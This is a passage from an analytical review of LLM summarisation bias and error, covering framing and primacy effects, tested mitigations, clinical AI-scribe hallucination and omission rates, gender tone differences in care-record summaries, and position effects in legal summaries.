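For Llama-3-8B, weighted token decoding gave the lowest rate of tone changes, 13.6% against 14.5% for the basic run, a difference of nine reviews in a thousand. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. Weighted token decoding was also the best of 15 methods tried, and even if none of them had any effect, the best would probably look slightly better than the basic run.

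The other two models show much larger changes, in opposite directions. All 15 methods made Llama-3.2-3B change the tone of reviews more often and Phi-3-mini change it less often. The basic runs are a more likely cause than the methods, because such different methods are unlikely to all harm one small model and all help another. Under the five prompt methods, both models changed the tone of about 24% of reviews, almost regardless of the instruction. Llama-3.2-3B's basic run was well below that level and Phi-3-mini's was well above it. The preprint lists the prompts for the mitigation runs but not the basic summarising prompt, so readers can't check what else differed.

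The local-explanation guard cut Phi-3-mini's rate from 34.5% to 22.5%. That drop is about six standard errors, too large to be chance, but it isn't good evidence for this guard in particular, because the counterfactual and self-help prompts did almost as well, at 22.8%.

In the interview results, the self-awareness prompt lowered the rate slightly for all three models, from 22.1% to 20.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 21.9% to 21.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.2% to 24.9% for Phi-3-mini. Even taken together, these drops are small enough to be due to chance. The ten methods that changed how the text was divided, its order or the choice of words all raised the rate for every model, whether compared with the basic run or with the average of the five prompts.

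Mirostat did worst on interviews, with 31.2%, 31.3% and 34.3%, likely because of its target surprise of 2.0. That target corresponds to a probability of about 14%, but a model summarising a text often assigns its next word a much higher probability. Mirostat would then keep raising the temperature, which makes less suitable words more likely.

### The side effect of suppressing negative words

Weighted token decoding can stop a summary from sounding harsher than its source, but only by suppressing negative words, which makes complaints harder to express. In the basic runs on reviews, sentiment already shifted from negative to neutral several times more often than from neutral to negative, and this method should widen that gap.

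On interviews, the method raised the framing-change rate from 22.1% to 29.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 21.9% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 26.2% to 28.9% for Phi-3-mini. More than three-quarters of the interview shifts in the basic runs were between negative and neutral. Softened criticism would explain the increase, but the team didn't publish the directions of change for the runs that used the method.

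The framing-change rate counts shifts in either direction equally, though a shopper may not consider them equally bad. In the purchase experiment, people chose products more often after reading summaries that were wrongly positive. A shop that used this method to improve its score could publish more such summaries. The method also works on individual words, so it discourages "problems" in "no problems at all" as much as in a complaint.

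### Why the primacy scores rose

Testing each of the 15 summary methods on three models and two collections of texts gave 90 runs, and the primacy score rose in 89 of them. It fell only for Mirostat with Phi-3-mini on reviews, from 5.4% to 4.2%, which could be due to chance. But in most runs the summaries also became more similar to all three parts of the source. Weighted summaries, for example, raised Llama-3-8B's average similarity on reviews from 0.843 to 0.910.

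Part of the problem is the score itself. For Llama-3.2-3B on reviews, it moved differently from the average gap between the first and middle thirds:

| Run | First third | Middle third | Average gap | Primacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.018 | 7.4% |
| Self-awareness prompt | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.025 | 19.7% |
| Weighted summaries | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.018 | 15.4% |
| Partial summaries | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.016 | 14.8% |
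| Mirostat | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.015 | 12.2% |
| Shuffling | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.013 | 10.8% |

With Mirostat, the average summary leaned less towards the opening than in the basic run, but the score rose by almost two-thirds. This can happen because the score counts only summaries with a gap above 0.05. If gaps become more varied, more summaries will pass that threshold, even if others lean towards the middle and lower the average.

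The basic run is again a poor comparison. Close summaries seem to get high scores with or without a remedy, as in the unmitigated runs that Alessa and colleagues reported for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. The average of the five prompt runs is probably a fairer starting point, since those summaries are also close to their sources:

| Model and corpus | Basic run | Average of five prompts | Weighted summaries |
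|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 7.4% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 7.0% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 5.4% | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 5.1% | 16.4% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 4.0% | 19.5% | 9.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 4.9% | 16.2% | 7.4% |

By this standard, weighted summaries reduced primacy bias in all six cases and roughly halved it on interviews. The comparison assumes that the five prompts had no effect, which their near-identical results suggest but don't prove. On interviews, the method also raised the framing-change rate to between 26.6% and 29.4%. A likely reason is that the model summarises the last third without having seen the introduction or the earlier questions.

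Alessa and colleagues conclude that weighted summaries and Mirostat "showed promise in reducing framing changes and positional biases", but their own measurements mostly contradict this. Compared with the basic runs, weighted summaries raised the primacy score in all six cases and the framing-change rate in five. Mirostat raised the primacy score in five cases and the framing-change rate in four. The conclusion may still be right about weighted summaries and positional bias, but only if one rejects the basic runs as the comparison, which the team doesn't do.

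### Fact-checking instructions

The table below shows how the three fact-check instructions changed strict accuracy. In each cell, the first figure is for news from before the cutoff and the second is for later news.

| Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 26%, 21% | 19%, 15% | 12%, 8% |
| Prompt calibration | 27%, 22% | 17%, 15% | 3%, 3% |
| Knowledge-boundary prompt | 25%, 18% | 15%, 10% | 3%, 2% |
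| Epistemic tagging | 18%, 19% | 26%, 23% | 31%, 29% |

The preprint describes the knowledge-boundary prompt as a way to stop models inventing facts about events after their training. The prompt gives the cutoff date but then asks the model for "a good prediction" about later events, again with only "True" or "False" as answers. The models mostly became more inclined to answer "False". Llama-3-8B's acceptance of real post-cutoff items fell from 75% to 50%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 35% to 15%. This tendency also led both models to reject more of the negated items, which the preprint counts as an improvement for Llama-3-8B.

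Prompt calibration added an instruction to answer "False" if there was any doubt. This barely changed Llama-3-8B's strict accuracy. Phi-3-mini already rejected almost everything, and with the instruction it accepted only 3% of real items.

Epistemic tagging gave the best results for the two smaller models. On post-cutoff news, it raised strict accuracy from 8% to 29% for Phi-3-mini and from 15% to 23% for Llama-3.2-3B. Only Phi-3-mini's result is above the 25% expected from coin flips.

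A model can gain strict accuracy by getting better at telling real items from negated ones, or just by no longer giving the same answer to nearly everything. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of real items the model calls true, and F is the share of negated items it calls true. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of item apart has a d′ of 0. The published rates for post-cutoff news give these values:

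| Model | d′, basic instruction | d′, epistemic tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Phi-3-mini's large gain seems to come from losing its bias toward answering "False", since it became no better at distinguishing real news from negated news. Llama-3.2-3B did improve at this, but only to about the level of Llama-3-8B.

The confidence labels are of little use to a reader. Llama-3-8B marked over 98% of its answers as highly confident, for items from both before and after the cutoff. Phi-3-mini used the high label more often for real items from after the cutoff (98%), which it could not have learned about, than for those from before it (94%). Only Llama-3.2-3B used the low label often. Phi-3-mini gained the most while hardly using the low label, so the gain probably came from another part of the new wording. With tagging,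 Llama-3-8B's strict accuracy fell by two points on new events and eight on old ones, although Alessa and colleagues conclude that tagging "consistently improved factual reliability".

### Attention sorting, in its original task and in summaries

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, developed attention sorting for answering questions. They gave models a question about a fictional person and up to about 180 short biographies, only one of which had the answer. Models paid more attention to biographies near the end of the prompt, but at any given position they paid more attention to the right biography than to a wrong one. The method uses this difference:

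1. The model reads the prompt and produces the first token of its answer.
2. A program adds up the attention that this token gives to each document.
3. The program reorders the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last, where the model uses information best.
4. It repeats these steps if necessary, and then the model writes its answer.

In the San Diego version, a program sorts the paragraphs of a single text twice before the model summarises it. The preprint describes the order as least to most attended, but also describes the sorting as moving neglected parts later in the prompt. These descriptions contradict each other, because the stated order puts neglected parts first. If the program followed that order, it gave the best position to the paragraphs that already had the most attention.

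Summarization has no question that makes one paragraph relevant and the rest padding, so attention is a weaker guide to which paragraphs to move than it is in question answering. Attention sorting gave Llama-3-8B its highest primacy score on interviews, 20.7%, and raised the framing-change rate in five of the six cases.

*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether one round of sorting could replace five. An automated research system designed and ran the experiment and wrote most of the paper, which the human authors reviewed. The system used the same kind of biography questions, with prompts of about 28,000 tokens. It also tried subtracting or dividing out each position's usual share of attention before sorting.

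| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds | 95.5% | 70.7% |

One round was enough for the first model, which was trained to follow instructions. The second model, which has a strong bias towards recent text, needed all five rounds, each with its own sorting and answer. The correction closed only about a third of the gap between one round and five, and that figure may be too high, because the system chose the correction's settings on the same questions it used for the final scores. *Found in the Middle* (2024) had reported better results from combining reordering with a correction of the model's attention.

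Sorting clearly helps these models find one fact among many documents. Both are small 2023 models based on Llama 2, and neither test involved summaries.

### Remedies on stronger models

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested remedies on much more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The models summarized 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted everything the summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers measured how closely each extract matched the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of these extracts and found 96% accurate.

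When the models summarised a whole debate at once, the two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and the small Gemma 3 model favoured late speakers and left out many who spoke in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers the most evenly.

The simplest method was a line telling the model to give all speakers equal attention. It did not significantly change speaking-order bias in any model, and it significantly reduced how closely GPT-5's summaries matched the speeches.

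A method with two intermediate stages worked better. The model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. It then wrote one summary of all the issues, another of all the positions and so on, and finally combined these into a summary of the debate. The researchers fitted a curve to the results, and its published coefficients give the following expected scores for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last:

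| Model | Whole debate at once | Two intermediate stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The staged method made coverage more even in every model, but partly by representing the first speakers less well. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker lost more than the middle speaker gained. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since GPT-5 did better in a single pass than any of the other four models with the extra stages.

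This method resembles weighted summaries, but it divides the text by speech instead of into arbitrary thirds. Cunningham and colleagues consider this division essential because, in earlier research, a staged approach helped with scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but made summaries worse in other fields.

Instructions have similarly weak effects in other tasks. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers and reminded them to be aware of a particular bias. The reminder made both models less likely to follow a stated majority opinion, with GPT-3.5's rate falling from 52% to 26%. The reminder did not significantly change the effect of the answers' order. This method also requires the user to know which bias to name.

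Tone may be just as hard to control by instruction. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o-mini was asked to write positive, neutral and negative story endings, with and without "very" in the prompt. Adding "very" made little difference, and the endings tended to be too positive even when the prompt asked for negative ones. Writing a story is a freer task than summarising one, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries.

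### What users and developers could adopt

Someone using an ordinary chat assistant can change the prompt for free, but there is little reason to expect an instruction about tone or balance to help. Splitting a document at its natural divisions and requesting a summary of each part is more promising, though it takes several requests and produces a longer result. For recent news, turning on web search and allowing the model to say it doesn't know are better choices than any of the three fact-checking instructions.

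A developer could automate the staged method for meetings, hearings or debates. A debate with 25 speeches would need 30 requests: one for each speech, four for the themes and one for the final summary. The model reads each speech only once, so most of the extra cost comes from writing the intermediate summaries. The method suits summaries that should include every speaker, but would be a poor choice if the opening deserves more weight.

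The methods that act on word choice require control over the model's probabilities, and attention sorting requires access to its attention weights, so these methods mainly suit developers who run open models themselves. Weighted token decoding adds almost no computing time. Self-debias decoding needs a second calculation alongside the main one, which can nearly double the computation, and the local-explanation guard must generate an explanation every five steps. Attention sorting requires the model to read the whole prompt at least twice. The sentiment-aware training penalty proposed by Krasitskii and colleagues requires retraining the model but adds no computation to each summary.

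Before adopting any of these methods, a developer should compare summaries with and without the method, using the same prompt format, length limit and sampling settings. The whole San Diego study took about 360 hours of GPU computing, so testing one method would need fairly little computing time. With 1,000 reviews in each run, the test could reliably detect a drop in the framing-change rate from about 14.5% to about 10%. Confirming an improvement as small as Llama-3-8B's would take about 23,000 reviews per run, or fewer if both runs used the same reviews.

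## Summaries of health and care records

The UC San Diego study tested no medical text. Alessa and colleagues name healthcare as a field that needs safeguards, but neither the rates they measured nor their remedies can be applied to patient records, which have different authors, readers and standards for what a summary must keep. For example, making negative words less likely may be tolerable in a product summary, but in a medical note those words often state the findings.

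### Tone in long-term care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models describe the same needs differently for a man and a woman. The source texts were real descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020.

Rickman kept descriptions of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense with the person's sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then wrote a second version of each description, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and "woman" to "man". A program discarded pairs whose two versions differed in the number of sentences or words per sentence, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs.

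Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 (8B) and Google's Gemma (7B) were from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Because the paired texts had the same content, any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the model.

Two classifiers, SiEBERT and Regard, scored sentiment from 0 to 1. Rickman had rejected a third because it gave different scores to source texts that differed only in gender. Gemma's summaries scored higher for women, by 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard. SiEBERT marks each sentence as positive or not, so a difference of 0.042 means roughly four more positive sentences in every hundred. Llama 3's differences were small enough to be due to chance. T5's summaries were slightly more positive for men, and the classifiers gave conflicting results for BART.

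The two classifiers hardly agree with each other (their correlation is 0.09), so the word counts are better evidence. These are for Gemma:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

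The last row reflects a tendency to open a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" but a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". The word "despite" often appeared in statements that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. Llama 3 showed no significant difference for any theme or word.

The tone was more positive for women partly because the summaries left out their health problems, so it did not benefit them. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "health complications". Rickman also checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in its source, and found only 18 cases across all the models, so Gemma was omitting women's diagnoses rather than inventing men's.

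A framing-change rate could miss this gap, since both summaries might get the same label as their source. The gap averages only about 5% for physical health terms and 8% for mental health terms, but councils allocate care by need, so a single missing diagnosis could matter. Rickman did not test whether care workers would decide differently after reading the summaries. Newer models have replaced both Gemma 7B and Llama 3, and the contrast between those two models' results shows that findings from one model are weak evidence about another.

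### Invented and omitted details in consultation notes

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write the medical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) checked such notes sentence by sentence. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes this kind of software.

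Researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 notes that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. Most of the transcripts came from a public collection of mock consultations with family doctors. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and marked anything unsupported as a hallucination. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note as an omission. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

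| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The team graded the risk of major errors by combining two scales borrowed from medical device certification. One scale was for the likelihood of the error, from under 1% to over 90%, and the other was for the harm it could do, from a brief upset for one patient to the deaths of several.

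Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that contains instructions for colleagues and patients on next steps.

The percentages make the problem look smaller than it is. Notes averaged 29 sentences, with about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each. The 3.45% omission rate is calculated over every sentence in the transcript, including greetings and small talk, so the share of relevant statements omitted must be higher.

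The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over good and bad set-ups, so it is not an estimate for any particular product. One failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and one of the 18 experiments consisted of notes written by clinicians.

### Overstated research findings

Doctors and students also use chatbots to summarise medical research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

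- A generic drops the limits on who or what was studied, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A change from past to present tense turns a result from one sample into a standing fact.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation.

One original abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks, whether or not they were taking metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

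Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of these kinds. The table gives the share of summaries of the same abstracts that did:

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

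Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude more likely to make broad claims. Across all the models tested with this request, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they did not test this.

They also compared summaries of 100 full medical articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This doesn't mean broad claims were nearly five times as likely. If half the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, 83% of the models' would have.

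The headline measure mostly reflects changes in tense. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. Some of these changes are slight, such as "did not result in significantly more" becoming "does not significantly increase". But the separate counts show that the problem goes beyond grammar. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics into 51 of 200 summaries and removed them from 17.

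### AI scribes in clinics

At UC Davis Health in California, 31 doctors used a commercial AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. According to Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults, but 19 (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

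Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often dangerous. Nine of the 41 hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 64 omissions. Asgari and colleagues found the same pattern in mock consultations.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports much higher error rates in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. Most errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7.

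| Study | What the rate counts | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Draft notes with at least one | 11.5% | 18% |
| Kornblith | Summaries with at least one | 42% | 47% |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the unit of measurement. If each of a note's 29 sentences independently had a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The UC Davis rates may be low because the doctors worked from memory, without a transcript, and could report only the errors they noticed. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

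Human notes have faults as well. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small outpatient trial in which assessors rated 18 pairs of notes on a five-point scale. The AI scribe's notes were more thorough than the human ones (4.56 against 3.94) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, describes a larger trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two AI scribes with ordinary note-taking. Both scribes brought some improvement in measures of burnout but also produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

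### Audits and official guidance

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how the Canadian province had chosen its approved AI scribes. All 20 approved products had accuracy problems when the province tested them on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one test, and nine made things up.

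Two consultations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they do show that the province approved products after seeing them fail. Will Falk, a healthcare consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He may be right about the products, but that doesn't excuse the approval process.

Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, writes that 27 scribes are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. This is hard to reconcile with NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which says that a tool that summarises with generative AI probably counts as a medical device. The guidance also requires suppliers on the national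 register to have at least a Class 1 registration, the class for the lowest-risk devices. One explanation may be that manufacturers largely certify Class 1 devices themselves, so registration doesn't mean a regulator has checked the notes.

### Position effects in long records

A patient's record can span decades, so a summary that favours its oldest or newest entries could harm the patient. The kind of harm would depend on the order in which the software puts entries in the prompt. If the oldest come first, primacy bias would favour outdated diagnoses and drugs, and if the newest come first, the summary could leave out an old allergy.

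None of the medical studies above moved a fact to different places in a record to see whether the summary still included it, so the size of any position effect is unknown. Rickman's texts were at most 500 words long. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint on a tool built into a hospital's record system. The tool invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patients' records. This would suggest a position effect only if the ignored entries were relevant and mostly in the same part of the record, since even a good summary of a long record leaves most of it out.

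The omissions that Asgari and colleagues classed as major are weak evidence against a strong primacy bias in summaries of consultations. About 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's history, and 10% the explanation and plan. Consultations usually begin with the problem and end with the plan, so a strong primacy bias should have caused more major omissions about the plan than about the problem. However, the current problem may take up most of the conversation, which would leave more of it to omit.

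Order also matters when a speaker changes their mind. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one simulated case, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied. A summary that covered both statements equally would also be wrong, because the second replaces the first.

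Researchers could measure position effects by placing one important entry, such as a penicillin allergy, at the start, middle and end of otherwise identical records. They would need to keep its date the same, since it may be reasonable for a summary to treat old and new entries differently.

### Guidelines that change after training

The training cutoff matters little when a model only condenses a record, because this hardly depends on current medical knowledge. It becomes relevant when the software goes beyond the record, for example by suggesting actions or assigning clinical codes, both of which NHS England lists among the things AI scribes can do.

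Suppose a guideline published after a model's training cutoff lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment. The model's summary may report a patient's readings correctly but add that no treatment is needed. A doctor who checks the summary against the record will find no contradiction, because the error comes from the outdated threshold. Guidelines published shortly before the cutoff carry the same risk, since the model will usually have seen far more text about the old advice than about the new.

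Giving the model the current guideline should help but may not be enough. In tests on news, some models rejected most true claims about events after their cutoff, even with accurate evidence in the prompt. Keeping research results in the past tense, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend, offers some protection. It will always be true that a drug "was superior to placebo" in a certain trial, even if the claim that it "is an effective and safe treatment option" becomes false.

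The note-taking studies did not measure how often outdated advice enters a record. Most of them checked notes against the consultation, so a doctor's outdated advice would not count as an error if the note recorded it correctly.

### Remedies tested on medical text

| Remedy | What was tested | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Template with detailed style rules | 25 notes per version | Major hallucinations from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10 |
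| Fixed fields for a record system, with revised instructions | 25 notes per version | All hallucinations from 4 to 3, major omissions from 61 to 0 |
| Listing the facts before writing the note | 25 notes per version | Major hallucinations from 4 to 25, major omissions from 24 to 47 |
| Several AI agents instead of one model | Advice on treating strokes | Hallucinations from 33.6% to 20.6%, omissions from 38.5% to 24.5% |
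| Links from each sentence to the record | No comparison | None shown |
| Clinician review | No comparison of errors before and after | None shown |

The first three rows come from Asgari and colleagues. Their first prompt already included a template and an instruction to add nothing that was not in the transcript. The better version specified a standard medical layout and included instructions to mark a problem's status as "unknown" when nobody had mentioned it and to record important negatives, such as the absence of fever. If the errors were independent, the fall in major omissions would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The fall in major hallucinations, from four to one, could easily be due to chance.

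Fixed fields went from the worst result for major omissions to the best. The revised instructions added the same kind of style rules and limited the note to four headings. Both gains may be smaller on new patients, because the team kept revising its prompts using the same 25 consultations.

More than a quarter of all the hallucinations came from one failed experiment, in which the model listed the facts before writing the summary. A likely reason is that isolated facts lose their context, such as who said something or whether the doctor later ruled it out. Even a seemingly sensible extra step does not necessarily make a summary safer.

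Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful design can bring errors below human levels, based on an earlier study that reported one error and four omissions per human-written note. Notes by their own clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so their conclusion is better supported for hallucinations than for omissions.

A template also has to suit the model. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that prompt design improved notes but that different models gave different results with the same prompt. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of research summaries, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

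There is less evidence for automatic checks. Asgari and colleagues had a model review and revise its notes in two experiments, but their article gives no error counts for that step. The figures for several agents come from *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested treatment advice rather than summaries, and a fifth of the output still counted as hallucinated. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* proposes, but does not test, suppressing statements in which a model has low confidence. The models it tested hallucinated at rates of 23–25% on reports of operations to remove blood clots, and nearly half of those errors concerned which side of the body the vessel was on. A program could check that detail against the report.

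Linking each sentence in a summary to its source should make checking faster. The doctors who labelled notes for Asgari and colleagues used a similar tool, which highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. Nobody compared their work with that of doctors without the highlighting, so its effect on errors is unknown.

Most official safeguards rely on clinician review. NHS England tells users to review and approve every output before acting on it. CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario did not require users to confirm that they had checked a note, and that the auditor wanted the software to make this confirmation compulsory. Confirmation would show who was responsible for the note, but not how carefully they had read it.

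At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. If serious errors were as common in the untouched drafts as in the rated ones, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because doctors have less reason to edit a good draft. But an edited note can also contain an error that the doctor overlooked. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* that human reviewers missed some AI errors before the summaries reached patients.

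Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch, because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. A hospital could measure how well review works by inserting errors into practice notes and counting how many its doctors find.

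## Summaries and research answers in legal work

The UC San Diego study tested no legal text, so its rates don't apply to judgments, court filings or legal research. A lawyer reading a summary of a judgment mainly needs the holding (the court's answer to the legal question), which can bind later courts. Judgments are long and the holding may come late, so a summary that favors the start of the text can miss it. A summary can also drop a qualification that limits the holding. Research answers can be out of date if the law has changed since the model's training cutoff.

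### Long judgments and late holdings

In civil judgments of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the reasons begin with a recap of the lower court's decision. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) removed this recap before summarising because it contains nothing about the new decision. The remaining text averaged about 6,800 tokens, roughly 30 times the length of the guiding principles that state the result. A summary that relied on the opening of the full text could describe a lower court ruling that the Federal Court reversed.

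In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) gave five open models and GPT-4o mini a long text and a question, and asked for a summary that quoted passages as evidence. One of their four collections of texts, LexAbSumm, consists of legal decisions averaging 14,357 tokens.

The team recorded where each quoted passage came from and, for comparison, found the source passages closest in meaning to the reference summaries. The matching passages were spread evenly through the text in three collections but concentrated towards the end in LexAbSumm. All six models took too little evidence from the middle, and GPT-4o mini took a disproportionate share from near the beginning.

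The matching method may partly explain why matches cluster late in LexAbSumm judgments. A judgment's conclusion often restates earlier reasoning in brief, so a summary sentence may match the conclusion best even when earlier passages support it more fully.

### Training on shuffled documents

To reduce the position effect, Wright and colleagues generated 2,352 artificial documents with questions, summaries and evidence passages. They trained each open model once with the sections of each document in their natural order and once with them shuffled. Shuffling stops a model from learning that evidence tends to appear in a particular place.

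Training in the natural order made models quote more evidence but barely changed where it came from. Shuffled training reduced the position effect for some models, most clearly Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The results for Llama-3.1-8B also show the cost:

| Measure | Before training | Natural order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations that match the source exactly, all collections | 43.9% | 78.4% | 54.5% |
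| Relevance of cited evidence, science fiction stories (0 to 100) | 17.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Relevance of summaries, LexAbSumm (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.55 |
| Factual consistency of summaries, LexAbSumm (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

The first row matters most to lawyers, who can't put an approximate quotation in a court filing. This model quoted better with shuffled training than with no training, but far worse than with training in the natural order.

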